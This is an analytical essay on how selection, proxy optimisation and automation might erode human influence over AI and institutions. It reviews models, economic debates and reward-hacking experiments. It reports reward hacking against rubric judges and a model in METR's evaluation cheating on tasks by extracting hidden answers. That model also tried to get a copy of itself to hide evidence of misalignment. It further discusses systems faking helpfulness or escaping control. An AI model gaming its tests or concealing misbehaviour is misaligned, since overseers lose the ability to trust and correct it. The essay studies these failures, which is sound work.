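Suppose that people offer no rewards in normal times, serving them reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, and a shock comes on average once in 50 cycles. People restore only the systems that served them, and the systems cannot repair themselves. A family of systems that never serves disappears at the first shock, while one that always serves survives intact but grows 10 per cent more slowly in every normal cycle. A family in which a fifth of the systems serve loses four-fifths of its members in a shock, but only 2 per cent of its growth in normal cycles. After 49 normal cycles and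 one shock, it is about 13 times as large as the family that always serves. Lo and Zhao's formula gives the best proportion as the probability of a shock divided by the fraction of growth lost by serving, which in this case is one-fifth.

Lo and Zhao use the term "leakage" for help that goes to systems that did nothing to earn it. In this example, leakage quickly removes the reason to serve people.

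| People's accuracy in choosing which systems to restore | Proportion of systems that serve |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 95% | 15% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 85.5% or less | 0% |

Leakage also makes shocks a poor substitute for accurate rewards. In the earlier example with *r* = 0.05, people would restore 47.5 per cent of the systems that hadn't served them. Even if AI systems couldn't repair themselves, some service would survive only if shocks occurred in more than about 24 per cent of cycles.

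### When AI systems need people less

The insurance people provide is worth less to AI systems that can recover on their own. If shocks occur once in 50 cycles and people are perfectly accurate, selection favours systems that don't serve people at all once the systems' own capacity for repair reaches about a fifth of what people provide.

AI systems can reach that point by investing in self-repair. Suppose that serving people takes 10 per cent of a system's resources and guarantees that those people will restore it. If the system could get the same protection by using 9 per cent for its own backups, selection would favour the backups. Lo and Zhao find that service falls abruptly to zero as soon as backups become the better investment, rather than declining gradually as backups require fewer resources.

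Growth in the number of AI systems can have the same effect without any new technology if people's total capacity for repair is limited. Suppose each system's own capacity for repair is a tenth of the help it can expect from people. In the example, about 10 per cent of systems then serve people. If the number of systems doubles while people's total capacity stays the same, each system can expect half as much help, and fewer than 1 per cent serve people.

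People may also stop checking which systems deserve help. Checking takes effort, and everyone benefits from better AI systems whether or not they check. Lo and Zhao show that when these benefits are fully shared, the people who check gradually disappear. In their model, this happens through differences in birth and survival rates, which would be slow. Firms could abandon checks much faster by imitating competitors that don't pay for them.

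Even if selection preserves some service, it may not preserve enough. Lo and Zhao measure human success by the size of the human population, which grows when AI systems serve people and shrinks when they don't. A larger population can restore more systems, which encourages service and supports further growth. Likewise, a shrinking population can restore fewer systems, which discourages service and can lead to further decline. In one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in the timing of shocks, service reached the level people needed within ten human generations in 52 per cent of runs. If AI systems cannot repair themselves, humans cannot go extinct in the model, because the AI population shrinks when there are too few people to restore it.

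### Trade-offs that AI systems learn

Most real AI systems fall somewhere between fully serving people and ignoring them, and they often face a conflict between completing a task and following a rule. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies which ways of resolving that conflict spread.

In their main example, all copies of an agent face the same choice, and people reward the task in 80 per cent of generations and the rule in 20 per cent. Copies that make the rewarded choice reproduce, and the others do not. An individual copy has the best odds of reproducing if it always chooses the task, but a population that always did so would die out the first time people rewarded the rule. Long-run growth is highest when 80 per cent of copies choose the task and 20 per cent follow the rule, matching the frequency of the rewards. If 90 per cent chose the task, the population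 would grow about 4 per cent more slowly per generation.

This result holds only if a single event determines the outcome for every copy, such as a regulator's ban on a whole family of models. If each customer instead judged only her own copy, always choosing the task would be best for the population too. When the outcome is common to all copies only half the time, the best proportion is 88 per cent.

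A designer who doesn't know how often people will reward each choice can let the agent learn. In Brennan and colleagues' model, the agent counts past rewards in each situation and acts in proportion to them. With enough experience, its choices match what people reward, and it never chooses the task where they never reward it. But it also learns people's mistakes, so if they reward rule-breaking in a fifth of cases because they fail to notice it, the agent learns to break the rule a fifth of the time. By contrast, an agent with fixed weights on the two objectives will break any rule if the task is valuable enough.

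An agent can also lose what it has learned from people. Suppose it has met a situation 100 times, and people rewarded it each time for following a rule. Its developer then trains it in a test environment that rewards only completed tasks. It takes another 100 encounters before the agent chooses the task over the rule at least half the time, but a first violation becomes more likely than not after only 12. With ten times as much experience with people, these numbers rise to 1,000 and 37. Even then, if 100 copies were running at once, the first violation would probably come within four encounters each. An agent that gives recent events more weight is easier to change. If each new outcome moves it a tenth of the way towards that outcome, seven encounters are enough to make it favour the task, however much earlier training it has had.

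Designers can instead forbid an action, and no later training in the model can undo that. But if the prohibition is mistaken and people actually reward the forbidden action 5 per cent of the time, the whole population dies out after an average of 20 encounters.

Brennan and colleagues also tested small neural networks. Those that learned to predict which choice people would reward, and kept reviewing all their past experience, came close to human frequencies. Networks that learned to repeat whatever had earned them a reward tended to pick the more frequently rewarded choice every time. The difference was larger in unfamiliar conditions. The researchers raised the task's value to twice its highest level in training, in situations where people had never rewarded the task. The reward-seeking networks then chose the task with a probability of 69 to 83 per cent, compared with 8 or 9 per cent for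 the basic prediction networks. A prediction network with an extra input marking these situations did worse than the basic ones, choosing the task with a probability of 43 per cent. These networks are far simpler than language models, so the results show only that the training method can matter.

### Selection by developers

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues more generally that competition gives companies and armed forces reason to adopt whichever AI systems help them win, and to let those systems make more of their decisions. He expects this pressure to favour systems that deceive people, gain power and pursue their own interests, because such systems are better at surviving and spreading.

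Selection need not favour selfish AI systems, because developers choose which systems to copy. Breeders produced dogs that herd sheep, which wolves did not evolve to do. Developers have even more control than breeders, since they can test a model before release, retrain it and copy a good version exactly. Lo and Zhao's first result supports this conclusion, since service spreads whenever people's targeted rewards cover its cost.

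But breeders select for the traits they can see. Lo and Zhao examine this problem in a version of their model where people reduce the copying of systems they judge unhelpful. People misjudge one system in ten. Genuine service reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, faking service reduces it by 15 per cent, and escaping human control reduces it by 20 per cent. The table shows how fast each type multiplies relative to a system with no reduction in growth or copying.

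| Cut in copying for systems judged unhelpful | Openly unhelpful | Genuinely helpful | Fakes helpfulness | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Systems that genuinely serve people win only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A weaker penalty doesn't deter openly unhelpful systems, while a stronger one hurts helpful systems that people misjudge and misses those that fake helpfulness. If people judged perfectly, any penalty above 10 per cent would work. Developers who want to select for service therefore gain more from better evaluation than from harsher penalties.

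People also have to keep deliberately selecting helpful systems. If they stopped restricting copying and gave out help at random, and helpful systems made 5 per cent fewer copies per cycle than unhelpful ones, the ratio of helpful to unhelpful systems would fall by about 92 per cent over 50 cycles.

Hendrycks's argument is harder to answer when it concerns developers. A developer may prefer the safer of two models and still lose customers to a rival that releases the other one, and other institutions face similar competitive pressure. The strength of that pressure depends on how much caution slows a developer's growth. If careful testing made a developer grow 2 per cent more slowly each quarter than an equally large rival, its share of their combined market would take about 57 years to fall from half to 1 per cent. Governments could change the rules many times in that period. If the difference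 were 20 per cent a quarter, the same fall would take a little over five years. Lo and Zhao leave competition between developers out of their model, and nobody yet knows which figure is closer to the truth.

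## How could falling economic usefulness become a loss of influence over institutions?

Competition may push developers to release AI systems that serve people less well, and may push firms and governments to replace people with AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence through this replacement even if no AI system seizes power or disobeys its owner. It argues that institutions serve people largely because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation, and may stop once AI can supply the same things. The argument is informal. It uses no equations and doesn't estimate how strong each step is. Economic models support only the parts about wages and the labour share.

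### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. Kulveit and colleagues think people have even more influence simply because institutions need them. A café sells coffee at prices its customers can afford because it wants the wages they have to spend, and they have wages because other employers need their work. Even a dictator needs soldiers who obey orders and officials who turn up for work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped turn both into democracies after two generations.

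The misspecified objectives here belong to institutions. Firms pursue profit, finance ministries pursue revenue and growth, and security services pursue order. These goals are proxies for things people want, and they have worked tolerably well because serving people usually advanced them.

Suppose a finance ministry judges programmes by their effect on revenue. A training course costs 10 million a year and raises workers' earnings enough to bring in 15 million in tax, so the ministry pays for it. Then AI takes over much of the work the course prepares people for, and the extra tax falls to 5 million, so the ministry closes the course. The ministry's objective hasn't changed, and every AI system involved did what its owner wanted.

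In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the workers' welfare was an unmentioned attribute that survived because it helped to raise the proxy. Once it only competes with the proxy for money, Theorem 1 predicts that it will fall to its minimum. Kulveit and colleagues don't use this model, but they similarly warn that societies can drift away from human interests while each AI system follows its own instructions. A perfectly obedient system would only help the ministry find more courses to close, so giving individual AI systems better objectives would not necessarily solve the problem.

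### How the losses could spread

Kulveit and colleagues, like Hendrycks, expect competition to push firms into letting AI make more decisions. AI is also cheap to copy and exempt from the payroll taxes and safety rules that apply to human labour. People may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, leaving employers with fewer skilled applicants and more reason to automate. As wages become a smaller part of total income, firms have less reason to produce what workers want to buy. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people grow richer but direct less and less of the economy, and a harsher one, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities.

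Culture has so far spread through people, so an ideology that destroyed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and read cultural works, which weakens that limit. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed a volatile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it shows that a cultural pattern can persist because AI systems easily reproduce it. Researchers have also begun to measure how AI influences people in individual conversations.

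States depend on people for taxes, security and the daily work of applying the law. A soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes his neighbours, but an autonomous weapon designed to obey would fire. AI surveillance could also let a government stop a protest before it starts. If AI systems draft and interpret the laws, citizens may need other AI systems to tell them what the laws mean.

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one of these areas to cause losses in the others. Tobacco companies, for instance, used their money to influence legislation and public attitudes to smoking. Trying to fix the problem in one area can also shift it to another. If a government supports people who have lost their wages, they become dependent on the government while it depends less on them.

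The same links could work in people's favour. A government that still answers to its voters can tax AI companies, and a public that distrusts AI can elect such a government. Kulveit and colleagues describe the links as neutral between good and bad influences, so we can't conclude from the links alone that human influence will decline. For that, the incentives to replace people must also be stronger than the pressures that restore their influence.

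### Higher wages and a smaller share

A standard economic model shows how workers can become richer while their part of the economy shrinks. Let output *Y* depend on AI capital *K* and labour *L* with equal weights:

*Y* = (½√*K* + ½√*L*)²

This formula has an elasticity of substitution of 2. The elasticity measures how readily firms replace labour with capital when their relative cost changes. When it is above 1, capital accumulation reduces the labour share. If *L* stays at 1 and markets are competitive, the labour share is 1/(1 + √*K*) and the wage is ½√*Y*. The last column of the table shows how much output the economy would lose if everyone stopped work.

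| AI capital | Output | Labour share | Wage | Output lost if everyone stops work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 75% |
| 100 | 30.25 | 9.1% | 2.75 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 1.0% | 25.25 | 2% |

Wages rise fifty-fold, so workers can buy far more. But if they own no capital, the share of the economy's income they control falls from half to 1 per cent. A general strike would once have been catastrophic for the owners of capital, but by the last row it would do them little harm.

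*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similar result in a larger model. AI reduces the labour share whenever the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is above 1, but wages keep rising unless the elasticity passes a higher threshold.

Past data do not clearly support an elasticity as high as 2. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other industrialised countries combined. With an elasticity of 0.92, the same accumulation of capital would raise the labour share from 50 to 60 and then 69 per cent. However, the estimates cover all kinds of capital and use data that end by 2021, and AI may replace workers more easily than buildings and older machines did.

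Automation can also reduce the labour share when the elasticity is low, by moving tasks from workers to machines. Autor and Kausik estimate that a lower labour share would raise average wages in all twelve countries, and that its decline accounted for about 16 per cent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. The size of these effects is doubtful because their formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so the results depend on whether capital is counted in dollars or thousands of dollars. Autor and Kausik caution that wages would fall if the labour share dropped because firms had gained market power.

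### When wages collapse

Wages do not always rise with automation. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy where work consists of many small tasks that differ in complexity, measured by how much computing they require. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one holds back the rest.

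One of their examples has ten units of capital for each unit of labour and very strong complementarity. The table shows how this example changes as automation advances and capital stays fixed.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

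At first automation helps workers, because they can concentrate on the tasks that machines cannot do, and those tasks limit output. Once automation passes about 82 per cent, there are too many workers for the remaining tasks. The wage then drops by 85 per cent, to what a unit of capital earns, while output rises by another third.

Capital accumulation can keep automation from lowering wages, since more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. Wages may rise forever if there are always enough complex tasks that machines cannot yet do, but if machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse however much people save.

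*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises four simulated scenarios. In the first, automation continues at roughly its historical pace but is never complete. Wages keep growing, and total wages rise roughly in tandem with capital income. Full automation arrives after twenty years in the second scenario and after five in the third, and in both cases wages collapse before it is complete. In the fourth, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but some tasks remain hard to automate, and wages recover once enough capital has accumulated. The recovery might come too late to restore workers' political position if governments have already rewritten labour law or cut public education.

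A society could also reserve some jobs for people even when machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call these nostalgic jobs and give priests and judges as examples. Enough such jobs would keep labour scarce and wages growing. Reserving the job of judge would also preserve people's share of decisions, which matters even if very few people are judges.

### From income to political influence

The two examples show why the labour share is a poor measure of political influence. Labour receives about 9 per cent of income in both the middle row of the first table and the last row of the second. In the first economy, a general strike would reduce output by 17 per cent. In the second, it would stop production entirely, because only workers can do the last 9 per cent of tasks. Each worker earns little, but together they could still have a lot of bargaining power. Once machines can do those tasks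 too, a strike would reduce output by only 9 per cent.

Taxes provide another link between income and influence. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, cite a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a fraction of national income:

*s* / (1 + *εs*)

Here *s* is the labour share, and *ε* measures how strongly taxable labour income responds to the tax. If *ε* is 0.5, the maximum falls from 40 per cent of income to 8.7 per cent and then 1.0 per cent as the labour share takes the three values in the first example. The government would have to tax something else, and Irwin and colleagues fear that it would then lose its reason to look after citizens.

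This fear combines a government's incentive to train workers with its incentive to listen to them, but one can weaken without the other. In the first example, the most the government can collect from workers rises from 0.4 units to about 25 because wages have grown. Training that makes workers 10 per cent more productive is worth fifty times as much as before, so even if the cost of training rises as fast as wages, a government that cares only about revenue should still pay for it. But the government would now worry much less if workers threatened to withhold their taxes. If wages collapse, as in Korinek and Suh's example, the government may also lose its reason to train people.

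Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", a surcharge on the use of AI models at the point of sale. It could replace the lost revenue, but it would also make the government's budget depend on AI use instead of wages. They therefore urge governments to introduce such taxes while governments still have an incentive to serve citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, which live largely on income from resources such as oil. These governments need little tax from their citizens and can use their resource income to keep elites and the army loyal. Autor and Kausik note that mineral-rich economies often have a low labour share, wide disparities in wealth and poor records of democratic freedom. Their counterexample is Norway, a democracy that saves its oil revenue in a public fund.

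Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, as many countries adopting AI are today, and it has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of revenue, though we can't tell from one country how often they do. AI could weaken citizens' position more than oil does, because it could also replace many of them at work. An oil-rich government still needs people to staff its ministries and police its streets, and those people can refuse orders.

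*How to Count AIs* (2026) considers a similar objection to its proposal for companies run by AI systems. It replies that the returns from automation will flow somewhere in any case, and that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. People would keep these formal rights, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes would count for as much if the state no longer depended on voters and relied on AI systems to carry out its policies.

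### Do the owners of AI capital keep their influence?

People can also receive income from capital they own. In the last row of the first example, 99 per cent of output goes to the owners of AI capital. If those owners are people, people's share of resources is still 100 per cent. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique of the paper, makes this its main objection to the economic part of the argument. AI systems own nothing by default, and human owners can use AI advisers to invest as skilfully as anyone. If the law did allow AI systems to earn wages, competition among easily copied systems could push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left.

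Kulveit and his co-authors replied in the online discussion that it is hard to own the right assets during radical technological change. Their paper cites an argument by Millidge that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong initial position. Suppose a family owns 1 per cent of all capital and earns 5 per cent a year, while total capital grows by 20 per cent a year. After ten years, the family is 63 per cent richer but owns only 0.26 per cent of the total. Existing owners can fall behind in this way, but this doesn't show that people as a group would, because the entrepreneurs who overtook the aristocracy were also human.

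Another reply is that property rights depend on a state willing to enforce them. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but if nobody could earn wages, everyone would be like a pensioner who may starve if he loses his pension. The critic suggests that the state could give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. People would then depend less on each year's budget, but they would still depend on the state to protect their investments.

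The replies also distinguish nominal control from real control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another participant objected that the British monarchy's loss of power looks more like a violent takeover than gradual disempowerment. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, James II lost his throne, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to others.

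The ownership objection shows that people's share of resources need not fall along with the labour share, but it doesn't show who controls the capital. In Pinter's model, people receive all the income, yet AI agents can still divert most of the computing capacity. A shareholder who cannot tell whether her AI adviser is investing well has formal authority over her wealth but little real authority. The critic accepts that the objection could fail in this way, but thinks this would require fairly serious misalignment.

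### Misalignment or concentrated power?

The critic argues more broadly that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people. Only a few people lead the most powerful states and AI companies. If their AI systems advised them truthfully, they would know they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to agree on a way to stop it. The critic thinks everyone could lose power even with well-aligned AI, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

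Some of the disagreement is about the word "aligned". In the discussion, Kulveit accepted the critic's claim if aligned AI means AI that carries out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, but rejected it if aligned AI only does what its developer wants and handles conflicts without terrible mistakes. AI of the second kind might serve a government as an institution, leaving ministers to approve decisions they don't understand. Or it might serve one president personally, which would be a step towards dictatorship. Most citizens would lose influence in both cases.

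Others doubted that good advice would be enough, since political leaders often ignore it now. A leader might also knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards. If enough rivals took that deal, the rest would find it harder to refuse.

The critic also tried to make the best case for the hypothesis. In this scenario, companies compete to sell AI systems that flatter their users, and the public gradually accepts AI systems spending resources on things that no human values. Truthful systems become unpopular because they criticise this spending. The critic found the scenario more convincing than expected but still unlikely.

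For most people, it may make little difference whether their influence passes to AI systems or to ten billionaires. A measure of humanity's total share of influence would miss a shift to the billionaires, because they are human. The two cases also need different remedies, since spreading the ownership of AI capital would reduce concentration but do little about AI systems that ignore their owners.

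### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that they include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that could stop it. He adds that they treat technology as the main cause of social change, although people decide how to use inventions and often fight over them.

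He adds that people act on what they expect. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, workers who expect AI to make them powerless may organise or vote for restrictions years before it could. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, whether or not the technology ever arrives.

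This criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss resistance. They consider regulation, taxes on AI and cultural norms that favour human control, but they expect countries that adopt such measures to fall behind those that don't. Jedlička is right that they never weigh resistance against competition, and their conclusion depends on which is stronger. Conflict could also make matters worse, because a government that feared unrest might automate its police sooner.

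The critic who raised the ownership objection is more optimistic about resistance and suggests dealing with the problem as it emerges, since a gradual process gives people time to understand it. That plan works only if people can still correct AI systems when the evidence becomes clear.

### A model of policy myopia

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) uses a model to try to show how that power could disappear. The model starts with governments that respond to visible crises and neglect slower dangers. AI systems that compete for attention make the crises more vivid. Officials hand more decisions to AI to keep up, and the experts who could have checked those decisions leave or lose practice.

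The model tracks human capacity *C*, the ability of institutions to contest and change what AI systems recommend. Its central equation is

*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ × (1 − *δDₜ* − *αuₜ*)

where *D* is the share of decisions delegated to AI, and *u* is 1 in years when people don't use their capacity and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets *δ* at 0.08 and *α* at 0.09. With full delegation and no practice, capacity shrinks by 17 per cent a year, so half of it is gone in under four years and only 6 per cent remains after fifteen. As capacity falls, institutions delegate more.

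Sahoo concludes that the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 50 years under other values of *δ* and *α*. Formal rights to challenge AI decisions only delay it. He recommends protected budgets for long-term work and a rule that people must deliberate on the most important decisions, even if this is slower.

Much of this conclusion is built into the equation. Nothing in it can increase capacity, so capacity can at best stay constant, and any steady amount of delegation eventually reduces it to nothing. Different values of *δ* and *α* change only how long this takes.

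The historical evidence is also weak. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation. He describes this as a fall from 86 to 52 per cent of total federal spending, which cannot be right because the total was several trillion dollars. Even correct figures would show only that governments can neglect prevention without advanced AI, since the US government was not delegating these spending decisions to such systems for most of that period.

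Adding recovery to the equation substantially changes its long-run result. Suppose that institutions lose 17 per cent of their remaining capacity each year, but train new experts and so rebuild 5 per cent of what they have lost. Capacity then settles at about 23 per cent of its original level instead of vanishing. If they rebuild 17 per cent of the lost capacity each year, it settles at half. Sahoo cites evidence for his two parameters on how quickly people and organisations lose skills, but the model would also need evidence on how quickly they can regain them.

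## Do real AI systems behave as the models assume?

In many recent experiments, true performance falls once a system has been trained far enough on a proxy, and some systems exploit their tests instead of doing the task. These results support the models' account of how a misspecified objective does damage. There is much less evidence that people are losing influence. Nearly all the experiments measure the quality of answers as a stand-in for true utility, and only a study of users' conversations and one company's rating of its own work come close to measuring human influence. Nobody has measured the quantities that determine how much capacity AI agents would divert in Pinter's economy.

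### Pushing a proxy further

Researchers can tell that a proxy has failed only if they also know the true score, and human ratings are too expensive to collect in the numbers required. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and then optimised a language model against those smaller models.

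The gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy kept rising. One of their methods, called best-of-*n*, has the language model write *n* answers and uses the proxy to pick one. The gain in gold reward then followed the formula

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the model's original behaviour, and *α* and *β* depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and is back to zero at twice that distance. For example, if picking from 32 answers gave the highest gold reward, picking from about 60,000 would be no better than taking a single answer at random. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula after testing up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results with 60,000.

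More training data gave a higher gold reward and less over-optimisation. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from the original behaviour in both.

The fall in the gold reward also shows that the proxy's errors either had heavier tails than a normal distribution or were related to the answers that optimisation favoured. If the errors had been independent noise, either bounded or normally distributed, the gold reward would have kept rising with the proxy, as it does in Kwa and colleagues' light-tailed case.

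Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much true improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, the rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*. The average gain then cannot exceed

*σ* × √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

where *K* is the KL divergence that designers allow, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Suppose *p* is 1 per cent. Raising *M* from 600 to 300,000 then lifts the limit set by the data from 2.3 to 4.2 standard deviations, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the possible gain. Once *K* exceeds log(1 + 2*pM*), allowing still more optimisation doesn't raise the limit, and it risks making the answers worse.

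Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold reward grew with the square root of log *M*, which explained 99.2 per cent of the variation for the smallest proxy. Plain log *M* explained 99.0 per cent, so the experiment supports slow growth more firmly than it supports the exact formula. The researchers did not use human raters, and they selected or reweighted answers a model had already written rather than training a new model against the proxy.

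Other researchers have found the same rise and fall during training. Developers often reward a model using a rubric, a list of criteria that a second language model, the judge, marks as met or unmet. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics with a cheap judge and used a stronger judge from another company as an independent check. On medical questions, their largest model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and averaged 28.2 per cent over the last 200 of 600 steps, while its score from the cheap judge climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score dropped about 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge can be wrong too, but a constant bias would not make its scores fall as training continued.

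A score that has fallen from its peak may still be higher than it was before training. In Neth's terms, such a fall shows an ideal proxy loss but not necessarily an actual one. Two recent experiments found actual losses:

- In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning became 43 percentage points less accurate on 320 questions it had not seen in training. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 the other way round. Its answers became longer, cited more and sounded more like a lawyer's.
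- *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) has a better measure of truth, because an exact checker scored every answer. After 150 steps of training against a flawed checker, the proxy stood at 0.94, but the true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. In a second run it fell to 0.64.

The legal model shows no sign of early improvement either. On a smaller test, its accuracy was 50 per cent at step 15, 44 per cent at step 30 and 33 per cent at step 45, out of 476 steps. A developer who planned to stop at the peak would have had almost no time to do so.

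A flawed proxy doesn't always do damage, and one kind of flaw examined in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* did none. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest reason. A proxy equal to true reward plus a constant has the wrong value everywhere but ranks every answer correctly. The paper also summarises work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found conditions under which true reward rises steadily, rises and then falls, falls immediately, or falls before it improves. This variety fits the theory that the outcome depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

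### What happens to qualities the rubric omits

Theorem 1 predicts that optimisation will sacrifice attributes that the proxy omits and that compete with it for resources. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) provide the best available test because they separate the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. A panel of three leading language models then marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

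With the cheap judge, training increasingly exploited the judge's mistakes. The judge might, for example, accept an answer that supplied only one of two required facts. Mahmoud and colleagues measured what proportion of the criteria the judge had newly marked as met were rejected by the whole panel. This proportion rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not grow.

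The strong judge did not fix the rubric's flaws, however. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but when it judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent. The table shows the average changes in the panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Change after training |
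|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent to avoiding errors and unwanted content. It is easier to list the facts a good answer needs than all the ways an answer can mislead. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false.

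The pattern resembles Theorem 1 in that one quality improved at the expense of others that the rubric largely ignored. But training stopped long before the neglected qualities reached their floors. The rubric also gave correctness a little weight, so the problem is partly that the weights were wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their explanation as correlational because they did not test whether adding penalties for errors would restore quality. They could do only one training run for each setting. The panel also consists of language models, which may have the same blind spots as the judges.

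An owner could easily have missed the decline, because the model trained with the strong judge kept improving until the end on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. About three-quarters of that benchmark's weight also goes to things an answer should contain, so it partly has the same gap as the rubric.

Cost is one reason developers use weak judges. The stronger judge in Yang and colleagues' experiment costs about 20 times as much as the cheap one, so the researchers could afford it only for occasional checks. Owners in Pinter's model similarly decide how much to spend on verification.

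### Working for the score instead of the task

Pinter takes his example of an agent that games its tests from work on coding agents by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025). A more recent case comes from the evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol published in June by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models' capabilities.

METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated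 these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

An employer would expect the model to manage tasks of about a day and a half based on the first figure, but nearly seven working weeks based on the last. METR considers none of the figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several long tasks, and 270 hours is far outside the range that its tasks can measure reliably. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its competitors.

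The evaluation supports Pinter's assumption that a capable system may pursue a score its owner doesn't value. It doesn't show how much capacity a deployed agent would divert, because METR counted attempts at test tasks, not computing time. The test also didn't include anything like a firm's profit, so it couldn't show whether the model would cheat less when honest work was worth more. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

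METR found the results partly reassuring because the misbehaviour was easy to see and OpenAI had detected and shared other incidents. It would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. This makes progress hard to judge from outside. If detected cheating fell by half next year, the objective might have improved, or people might have become less able to see what needs correcting.

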